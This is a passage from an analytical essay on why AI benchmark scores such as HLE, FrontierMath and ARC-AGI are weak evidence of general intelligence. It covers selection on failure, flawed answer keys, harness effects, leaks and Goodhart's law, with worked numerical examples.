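HLE covers many subjects, but not equally. According to *ReThinker*, 976 of the 2,158 text-only questions, or 45 per cent, are mathematics, and the next largest subject, computer science and AI, accounts for about 10 per cent. A system that got 84 per cent of the mathematics right and everything else wrong would score 38 per cent on these questions, level with the leading system in early 2026. Nobody suggests that the leading system performed this way, but its total score alone would not rule that out.

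The balance of subjects also affected the first results. On the text questions, o3-mini beat DeepSeek-R1 by 4.9 points. It scored higher in mathematics (18.6 against 9.1 per cent) but lower in the humanities (5.2 against 10.4) and in engineering. If the eight subject groups had counted equally, its lead would have been about 1.5 points. Phan and colleagues say that they emphasised mathematics to test reasoning that is useful in many fields. Mathematical reasoning may be that useful to people, but a test of generality would have to show whether the same is true for a model.

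Critics have also questioned the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025, the research company FutureHouse checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-searching program and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. Phan and colleagues state that reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

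In response, the organisers ran their own checks and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4 per cent of the public set's answers, and with about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 per cent rises to 25 per cent if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. They argue that a lone reviewer can miss something decisive, such as a paper from decades ago. This reasonably explains part of the gap, but even 15.4 per cent is a lot of disputed answers. It is also hard to reconcile with the statement in *ReThinker* that human experts average over 90 per cent.

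Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose that 3 per cent of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong official answer, and that the models were marked wrong on all of them. Those 2,100 would make up 16 per cent of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The 3 per cent is hypothetical, and reviewers would have caught some of the mistakes, but a low error rate among submissions can become a high one in the finished test.

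### Two equally good systems

The selection effect would remain even if every official answer were right. Suppose that systems A and B each solve a random 60 per cent of 1,000 items, independently of each other. If a test maker keeps only the 400 items that A failed, A will score 0 and B will score about 60 per cent, although the two are equally able. If the test maker had instead kept the items that B failed, the scores would be reversed.

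Suppose that A's maker releases a new version that also solves 60 per cent of the 1,000 items, but that its mistakes are unrelated to A's. It too will score about 60 per cent on the test. A chart of the scores would show a jump from 0 to about 60 per cent, though the new version is no better than the old one.

Selection also distorts measures of confidence. HLE's organisers asked each model how confident it was in its answers and found that stated confidence was far above accuracy, which they take as a sign that models make things up. But suppose A gives 60 per cent confidence for every answer. Its confidence matches its accuracy over all 1,000 items, but is 60 points too high on the 400 that it failed. This effect must account for some of the overconfidence in HLE's results, but probably not all of it, because the reported gaps of 73 to 89 points mean that the models were often nearly certain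 of wrong answers.

### Systems that make the same mistakes

Real systems don't make their mistakes independently. Let r be the correlation between A's and B's results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two systems fail exactly the same items. The chance that both fail an item is 0.4 × 0.4 + r × 0.4 × 0.6. Dividing this by 0.4, the chance that A fails, gives the chance that B fails an item A failed, 0.4 + 0.6r. So B's expected score on the selected items is 0.6 × (1 − r).

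| Correlation r | A's score on the 400 items | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 15% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

B has the same ability in every row, but its expected score ranges from 0 to 60 per cent depending on how closely its mistakes resemble A's. A score of 30 per cent doesn't show whether B is A's equal and shares many of its mistakes, or is a much weaker system that solves 30 per cent of everything.

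The same applies to a new version of A. If it is trained on much the same data, it will tend to repeat A's mistakes and score low. If its makers change the data enough to lower r to 0.25, it will score 45 per cent even if it has gained no ability. To find out whether it has gained any, one would have to test it on items chosen without regard to whether A failed them.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with 18 language models and four existing test sets. In two of the sets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used each model as a filter by training many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the examples and removing the examples that these classifiers usually got right. Then they tested all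 18 models on the remaining examples.

The models shared many of their mistakes. On one of the sentence sets, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 per cent (guessing would give about 33). Only one model did the filtering, so the others must have found many of the same examples hard. But the models did not share every mistake. Except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, each model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers used it as the filter, and none rose.

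The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that tests made this way may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining examples may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and luck decides the order. Either way, such a ranking may not show which model is best. Stronger filters also left more examples on which the human labellers had disagreed, much as HLE ended up with many disputed answers.

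We don't yet fully know whether HLE has the same problem. Its organisers screened questions with models from three companies, so exploiting one model's quirks was not enough for a question to qualify. Phang and colleagues thought that using several different models might reduce the unfairness to any one of them, though it would not remove the disputed labels. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes question-by-question HLE results for 19 models and 1,792 questions, covering 39 per cent of the possible model-question pairs. Researchers could use these results to estimate how much the models' mistakes overlap.

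### Why Bowman and Dahl oppose such tests

Samuel Bowman, who also worked on that experiment, had already criticised the method with George Dahl in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They say that collecting examples which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They want a higher score to be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. It no longer is when a model is used to filter the examples, because another system can gain points by making fewer mistakes than the filtering model or just by making different ones. Researchers therefore have an incentive to build systems that are "different without being better", for instance by training a new model only on data that the filtering model had never seen.

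A test made from A's failures can rank one system above another that solves more items overall. Suppose a third system, C, solves 800 of the 1,000 items, 200 more than B. These include all 600 that A solves and half of the 400 that A fails. C therefore scores 50 per cent on the test, below B's score of about 60.

Bowman and Dahl also object that selection removes skills from the test. For example, if the filtering model is already good at negation, few questions about negation will remain, and a later system that can't handle the word "not" may lose few points. They note that anyone could make a test entirely from a system's errors, like the daily list of inputs that Wolfram Alpha fails to interpret.

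Test makers still have a practical reason to select items that systems fail, because items that every system solves don't help to compare them. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand hard items are enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81 per cent, but that detecting one from 98 to 98.1 per cent takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that a set of 500,000 examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over a million dollars. Discarding the items that models already solve costs much less.

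Bowman and Dahl accept that tests must become much harder, much larger or both, but they object to letting one model's mistakes determine what counts as hard. A test maker could choose hard questions without running any model on them, for instance by asking experts to rate their difficulty. The scores would then not depend on any particular model's mistakes. The drawback is that some questions might turn out to be easy for every model.

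### Turing's reply about a single failure

The idea of judging a machine by a question it can't answer is older than any AI benchmark. Alan Turing discussed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced his imitation game, where a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. What he called the mathematical objection starts from results in logic showing that, for any given computer of a certain kind, there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. The objection is that people don't have this limit and so must be superior.

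A simple version of such a question is "Will you answer no to this?", put to a machine that can only reply yes or no. Yes is wrong because the machine has not answered no, and no is wrong because it has. But a person who may only reply yes or no has the same problem. Turing's main reply was similar. He said that nobody had proved the human mind to be free of such limits.

He added that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does. Someone who finds a question that a machine gets wrong has won only a "petty triumph" over that one machine, because another machine might answer it correctly. In the example above, B solves most of the problems that A fails, though it is no cleverer than A.

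Turing's reply counts against the failure claim, which says that a system lacks general intelligence if it fails any of the problems. The reply doesn't defend a system that fails nearly everything. Wolfram Alpha can't plan the dinner or do most other tasks, and saying so is a fair description of its range rather than a petty triumph over it. We need to know how many kinds of task a system fails, not only that it fails one, to tell whether it has a few gaps or fails nearly everything.

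### Searching until nobody finds a failure

Some researchers would still use failures to decide when a system has become general. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg, who had earlier defined universal intelligence with Hutter, how to measure progress towards AGI. Legg said he would first want a very comprehensive set of tests, with human results on them. If a machine matched people on all of these, he would invite others to look for tasks that people can typically do and the machine can't. If "even with effort, you can't actually come up with new examples", he would call the machine an AGI. He accepted that an undiscovered gap might remain, but thought it would make no practical difference.

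ARC Prize, the foundation behind François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, uses a similar criterion. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, a representative said that AGI will exist "when we can no longer come up with problems" that people can do and AI can't, and that it doesn't exist as long as anyone can find one.

One clear failure refutes the claim that a system can do everything people typically do, just as one calculating tool refutes the broadest success claim. But one failure doesn't refute the weaker claim that the system can do a wide range of tasks, which is what the working definition requires. Some people can't recognise faces, for example, though most people do it easily, and nobody thinks they lack general intelligence.

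Legg has also used a looser definition. Marcus's *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* quotes a post in which Legg defined AGI as better than typical human performance on "virtually all" the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that dramatically moved the goalposts. The word "virtually" matters because it allows a few failures, whereas under the search criterion a single good example is enough to rule a system out. It also makes the definition easier to apply to people, who have gaps too, but somebody has to decide how many failures are too many.

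Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because it depends on where people looked. If they had only tried integrals from a textbook, Wolfram Alpha might have come close to passing. If they can only type questions, they won't discover that a system can't follow a video, or, if every session starts afresh, that it can't remember yesterday's conversation. Legg said that the benchmarks of 2023 didn't cover either ability.

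### How much a clean record shows

A tester who finds no failures in a random sample of tasks can still estimate an upper limit on the system's failure rate. Suppose the system does all 300 tasks drawn at random from a large collection. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws.

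This limit applies only to the collection the tester drew from. If the collection was calculus problems, the 300 successes are not evidence about dinners. Even for the right collection, the failure rate could be just below 1 per cent, which is nearly 10,000 failures in a million tasks.

Those failures might also have something in common. Suppose that half a per cent of the tasks require remembering something from the day before, and that the system fails all of these but does everything else. If a tester draws 300 tasks at random, there is about a 22 per cent chance that none of them will require this ability, and the tester will see no failures even though the system lacks something important. Someone who suspected a memory problem and tested for it would find it in two days.

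A deliberate search is therefore better for finding a particular gap, and a random sample for estimating how often a system fails. If searchers publish 50 failures, readers can't tell how reliable the system is unless they also know whether the searchers made 100 attempts or 100,000. If the searchers report no failures, the rule of three doesn't apply, because they didn't choose their tasks at random.

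Recording the attempts would make a search more informative. Bowman and Dahl suggest supplementing benchmarks with occasional competitions, in which people try to find valid failures in several systems and the organisers compare how hard those failures were to find. If the same searchers, working under the same rules, needed about 20 attempts to find each failure in one system and 200 in another, that would be evidence that the second is more dependable on the sort of task the searchers thought to try. This would also avoid the unfairness to A in the earlier example, because people would search for failures in each system separately.

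### Failures on tasks that people find easy

Supporters of the ARC-AGI puzzles have a good answer to much of this. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In 2025, when the second version came out, ARC Prize's representative told Scientific American that the foundation tests its puzzles on people and that the average person can do them. Advanced AI systems still struggled with them, though some could pass graduate-level exams, an uneven pattern the representative called "spiky intelligence".

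On this view, a failure is more informative when the task is easy for people. If a model can't find a rule that most adults see within minutes, it seems to lack an ability that ordinary people have and probably use elsewhere, so researchers learn where to look for what is missing. They don't learn this from a low score on HLE, whose reviewers tried to keep easy questions out. Nobody would call a model less general for not knowing about the hummingbird's tendons, because almost nobody knows about them.

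The puzzle makers were looking for tasks that people can do and AI can't, so they were also selecting for failure. Testing the puzzles on people shows that they are fair to people, but doesn't remove the selection against the models. Suppose a model could do 95 per cent of the puzzles that people find easy. On a test made from the remaining 5 per cent, people would score near the top and the model near zero, as if it had no ability of this kind. The size of the gap on such a test is therefore poor evidence of how much the model lacks.

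Researchers can check whether the failures point to a real missing ability. They could work out what the failed tasks have in common, write new tasks of the same kind, and test the model on them without discarding any. If A's 400 failures were bad luck spread over every kind of task, it would solve about 60 per cent of the new ones. If most of the failures involved, say, keeping track of left and right, it would also do badly on the new tasks about left and right. Davis and Aaronson came close to such a check with eight questions about eclipses seen from the Moon, which they wrote before testing began. GPT-4 did badly on them even with Wolfram Alpha, which suggests a real weakness, though eight is a small sample.

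A later success needs the same care. Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if a model did well on his puzzles, one would also have to look at how it did so. If its makers had trained it on millions of similar puzzles, it might still be relying on memory. New puzzles in the same format might not reveal this, since the training could have covered those too. A better check would be a task that needs the same skill in another setting, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar card game by watching a few hands.

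## Why harder and newer problem sets leave the question open

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when top systems score too high on it to be distinguished from one another. Test makers usually respond with a new test. Some write harder problems, hoping a narrow system will get stuck. Others write unfamiliar problems, which a system can't have practised. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now come close to full marks on a test of each kind.

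### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made *FrontierMath Tier 4*, one of the hardest mathematics tests for AI. It contains 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, which can take experts weeks to solve. Two are published as samples, and the other 48 are kept for testing. A model may run Python programs while it works. It doesn't have to prove its answer, so it can earn a point even if it can't justify the answer.

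When FrontierMath Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 15 out of 48, or 31 per cent, for GPT-5.2 Pro. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. This left open whether Astra was generally intelligent.

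Astra also took a different version of the test from the earlier models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the final figure at 42 per cent. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If the errors in all 19 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent on the old version. Some of the errors may not have had that effect, so the highest possible score was probably higher. Still, part of the rise to 97.6 per cent may have come from repairing the test.

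### Problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test made of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so that a program can check every step. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

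Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* why the earlier evidence was flawed. AI companies had announced solutions to several open problems, but, as Terence Tao had complained, they announce their successes and not their failures. They also often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped. Using a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget addresses these complaints. Because the problems are open, a model can't have memorised the solutions, though it may still solve one by rearranging known techniques.

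Of the five models tested, Astra solved 2 of the 68, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this cost $405, so it didn't count.

That third conjecture, from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. One example is {1, 2, 4, 8}, whose largest number is 8, or half of 2⁴. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that in such a set of n numbers, the largest could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any fraction, some large set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

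With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, including 172 that failed on 56 of the other conjectures. Epoch AI concluded that such breakthroughs were real but still fairly uncommon. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take a huge amount of work. An earlier OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

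Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that two months later, by 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which had released over 700 proofs that month. Future models may see these solutions in training, so Epoch AI suggests leaving out any conjecture solved before a model's training ended and comparing all models on the rest. This would deal with the leaks but bring back selection on failure. For example, if Epoch AI left out the five conjectures that Astra solved, Astra would score zero on the other 63.

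Solving an open problem doesn't require a general system. In 1996, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. The conjecture was that three short equations are enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". EQP combined equations to get new ones, kept the useful results, and found a proof after about eight days. William McCune had built it to work with equations, and it could do nothing else.

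In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions. They wanted to know whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Each such triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, gives the solver two conditions, that the numbers aren't all red and that they aren't all blue. The solver found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof was about 200 terabytes.

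Bloom's list is better evidence of range than either of these results, because neither program could have attempted most of his conjectures. But the conjectures are all mathematical, and somebody has already stated each one in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, which is the harder part in much of mathematics.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

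François Chollet offered a different repair in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, however hard the task is, because a system's makers can buy skill. They can build the necessary knowledge into the system, as Wolfram Research did with integrals, or give it an enormous amount of practice. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, and without the weights and averages, his formula is roughly

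efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with.
- Experience is the relevant information that it takes in while learning.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game equally well. In invented units, the game's generalisation difficulty is 6 and each system has priors of 1. The first system learns from a few hands, which count as an experience of 1, so its efficiency is 6 / (1 + 1) = 3. The second needs thousands of hands, which count as an experience of 11, so its efficiency is 6 / (1 + 11) = 0.5. A test of how well they now play would show no difference between them.

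Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, much as Legg and Hutter defined complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. His ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical substitute. They rely only on knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the rules of other puzzles should help a system little.

### Narrow programs on unfamiliar puzzles

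The first version, ARC-AGI-1, could partly be solved by brute force. In 2020, the data-science site Kaggle held a contest to solve it. The winning program had a stock of simple operations on grids, such as rotating a shape, cropping the picture or picking out the largest object. It searched for sequences of these operations that turned the example inputs into the example outputs, then applied them to the test grid. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three, too many for a person to try but not for a computer. The program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, and the contest's entries together solved nearly half.

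Small networks have also done well. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which drafts an answer and then improves it by passing it repeatedly through the same small network. It has about 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. She trained it on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, and reported scores of 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. Several well-known language models of the time did worse. But the model can't read a sentence, and she had to train separate versions for sudoku and mazes.

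Both programs relied on the puzzles' format, which a programmer could prepare for because it was always the same and only the rules were new.

Chollet and his colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute force, and at first it did. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 per cent in 2025, but the best systems reached about 95 per cent in 2026. These were large language models that could also do many other things, so their result is harder to dismiss than the Tiny Recursive Model's.

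### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and that people can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with the median for people who completed the level.

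A language model needs other software to play a game. This software, called a harness, sends the model the state of the board, passes on its next action and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it also kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

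| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with its own memory features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. So on these games, retaining its earlier reasoning mattered more than how long it reasoned.

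In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for throwing away a model's reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games.

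ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. This is a good reason to use the harness for comparing models. But OpenAI has a point about comparing a model with people, since the human testers didn't forget their thoughts after every move. The adapter also differs from Wolfram Alpha, which did calculations for GPT-4, because it mostly lets Astra keep conclusions it has already reached.

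The press often ignored the difference between harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. In that harness, the two models differ by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the 92.1-point gap are the difference between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses.

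Even the lower score is high by human standards. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. This is consistent with the claim that people can solve all the games, because different people solved different ones. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI made the estimate itself and Astra's 62.7 per cent comes from other games. ARC Prize also found that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and admits that it didn't.

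ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system has this ability. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

Chollet's formula gives another reason for caution. Counting actions measures only the experience Astra gained during a game, but the formula also divides by priors, and outsiders can't tell how much Astra's training had taught it about such games, for instance through practice on copies of the 25 public ones.

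### Why a score rises

A higher score on a new test can have at least five causes, and a researcher would need different observations to tell them apart.

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Training towards the target | The gain shrinks on tasks that need the same skill in another format |
| Leaked items | The system does better on items it could have seen than on equally hard items it couldn't |
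| Faulty items | Older systems also score higher once somebody corrects the test |
| Help from surrounding software | The same model's score changes when only the software changes |
| A real gain in ability | The gain remains on new, correct items with the same software, and appears in other tasks too |

Training towards the target is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A teacher whose pay depends on a spelling test will drill the twenty words in the test, and the marks will rise faster than the children's spelling improves. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, apply the law to AI benchmarks. They also argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, but their point about benchmarks doesn't depend on that.

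AI companies can train towards a benchmark without ever seeing its questions. Much recent training has a model attempt problems that a program can mark, then reinforces the reasoning that led to right answers. FrontierMath, Lean proofs and the ARC games all consist of such problems. If this training mainly improved skills like those practised, a model would progress unevenly. In a small example from Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra has the record on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks, with 170, but it scores 164 on the software engineering index, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gap is too small to prove much, and Astra is still near the top on both.

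Leaks are a particular worry with FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says OpenAI has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it didn't, which is the opposite of what a leak should produce. But the 20 might be easier. Testing a model from a company with no access would help settle this. If that model solved 10 per cent of the 28 and 55 per cent of the 20, the 28 would be harder, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 25 per cent on them would start to look suspicious.

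In other cases the evidence of a leak is stronger. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks from public software projects. Landgrebe and Smith report that an OpenAI audit found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. They also describe an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. But a review of 55 studies found no method that detects leaks reliably in every setting.

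The same audit found flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 SWE-bench tasks, including checks that rejected correct programs. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Repairing a test can change the scores of models that haven't changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI found problems with two Tier 4 items in January 2026. One was a mistake in its marking program, and after correcting it Epoch AI could credit several models for answers they had already submitted.

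The clearest way to test the software's effect is to change the harness and keep the same model, as ARC Prize did. Comparing different products is less conclusive. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system in the comparison had solved. It was also the only one that could search the web, which Epoch AI considers the obvious explanation. To confirm this, someone would have to run ChatGPT Agent on the same problems without web search.

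Some of the recent rise is hard to explain without a real gain in ability. The two Erdős conjectures in the official run had no known solutions to leak, Lean checked the proofs, and the other four models had the same software and budget. Astra's 54.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 came in the Standard harness. These results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on renewed tests they couldn't have trained on. Landgrebe and Smith do accept that if a bad benchmark fails to show an ability, that doesn't mean the ability is missing.

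We don't know how far this gain extends. Both results come from tasks that a program can mark, and nobody has shown that whatever improved performance on Erdős problems also improved how well Astra plans a dinner.

Test makers can control some of the other causes by renewing their tests. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Their report, which language models drafted and people checked, recommends secret questions, monthly updates and measures of real work. New questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but companies can still train it on the same kind of question. Each new test can therefore measure progress for a while without settling whether its top scorer has general intelligence.

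### Two readings of the moved goalposts

After each of these successes, somebody says that the test didn't show general intelligence. Defenders of AI see this as a refusal to concede, an instance of the AI effect. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave a different explanation in his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. When a language model does something impressive, he says, people rightly conclude that it is more general than they expected. But they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought, a conclusion he calls the "missing update".

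A calculation with invented numbers shows that both conclusions can be right at once. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is general and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that only a general system could do a certain task. A general system would succeed at the task 90 per cent of the time. A system that isn't general would never succeed if the task needs generality, and would succeed half the time if it doesn't.

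| System is general | Task needs generality | Probability beforehand | Chance of success | Probability of this case and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |
| Yes | No | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| No | Yes | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| No | No | 18% | 50% | 9% |

The system then succeeds, which had a probability of 18 per cent. The chance that it is general rises from 10 to 50 per cent, because the first two rows account for 9 of those 18 points. The chance that the task needs generality falls from 80 to 40 per cent. If later tests show that the system isn't general, only the last row is left, so the task can't have needed generality.

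Someone who had been certain that the task needed generality would have to conclude that the system is general or admit that they were wrong about the task.

Benson-Tilsen also explains why success misleads people. If a person talks sensibly about an abstract area of mathematics, she can almost certainly recognise the same structures elsewhere and say what would follow if one of their properties changed. He calls it a "broken inference" to assume the same of a language model. Companies optimise their models for short, easily scored tasks with many examples, so a model can perform well on these without the understanding a person would need.

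In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski partly agrees. He had expected a machine that could hold a conversation to understand much more than language models turned out to. But he also takes seriously the possibility that language models resemble the first aeroplanes. If so, people were right that understanding goes with fluent conversation, and were wrong only in expecting it to arrive all at once.

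Demski's main objection is that a critic can always call whatever machines haven't done yet essential. He compares this to "god-of-the-gaps" arguments, which credit God with whatever science can't yet explain. He usually sees ways to build the abilities language models lack from the ones they already have. He asked Benson-Tilsen for concrete predictions, such as naming an analogy test that language models would keep failing.

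The Erdős results are relevant to one of their disagreements. Demski expected the language models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a good doctoral student interesting. He guessed that Benson-Tilsen expected them to know all the research papers and still be unable to write a new one. Bloom chose his conjectures so that solving any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and Astra solved two under controlled conditions. This favours Demski's view, although mathematicians have not yet worked out how much in the proofs is new.

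The case against treating success on a task as evidence of general intelligence is strongest when a clearly narrow program can do the same task. Brute-force search and the Tiny Recursive Model show that much of ARC-AGI-1 needs little general intelligence, and EQP and the SAT solver show the same for some open problems. Nobody has matched Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with a narrow program, so the claim that this test needs little general intelligence is still a guess.

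ARC Prize can't fairly be accused of moving the goalposts, because it announced in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. Benson-Tilsen would find it harder to commit to a test, because a benchmark needs scorable tasks. The achievements he considers the best signs of understanding are difficult to score, take a long time and have few examples to learn from.

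## When a score is evidence of general ability

Universities admit students partly on their exam marks. This is reasonable, because someone who does well in one difficult exam will probably do well in others, including exams in subjects they haven't studied yet. Wolfram Alpha's success with integrals supports no such prediction. The strongest reply to the narrow-tool argument is that this is true, but what a score shows depends on the kind of system that earned it, so the same score might reveal a lot about another system's general ability.

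### Why one exam predicts another for people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test also tended to do well on very different ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern since. In people, the average correlation between a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

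A correlation of this size supports useful but uncertain predictions. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.5, that scores on both follow a bell curve, and that someone is two standard deviations above average on the first, ahead of about 98 per cent of people. Her expected score on the second is one standard deviation above average, ahead of about 84 per cent. She could do much worse, but she has about an 88 per cent chance of scoring above average.

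Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, known as g. One way to calculate it is to give each test a weight and add up each person's weighted scores. The weights are the ones that make these totals account for as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, the totals account for this share of the variance:

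(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

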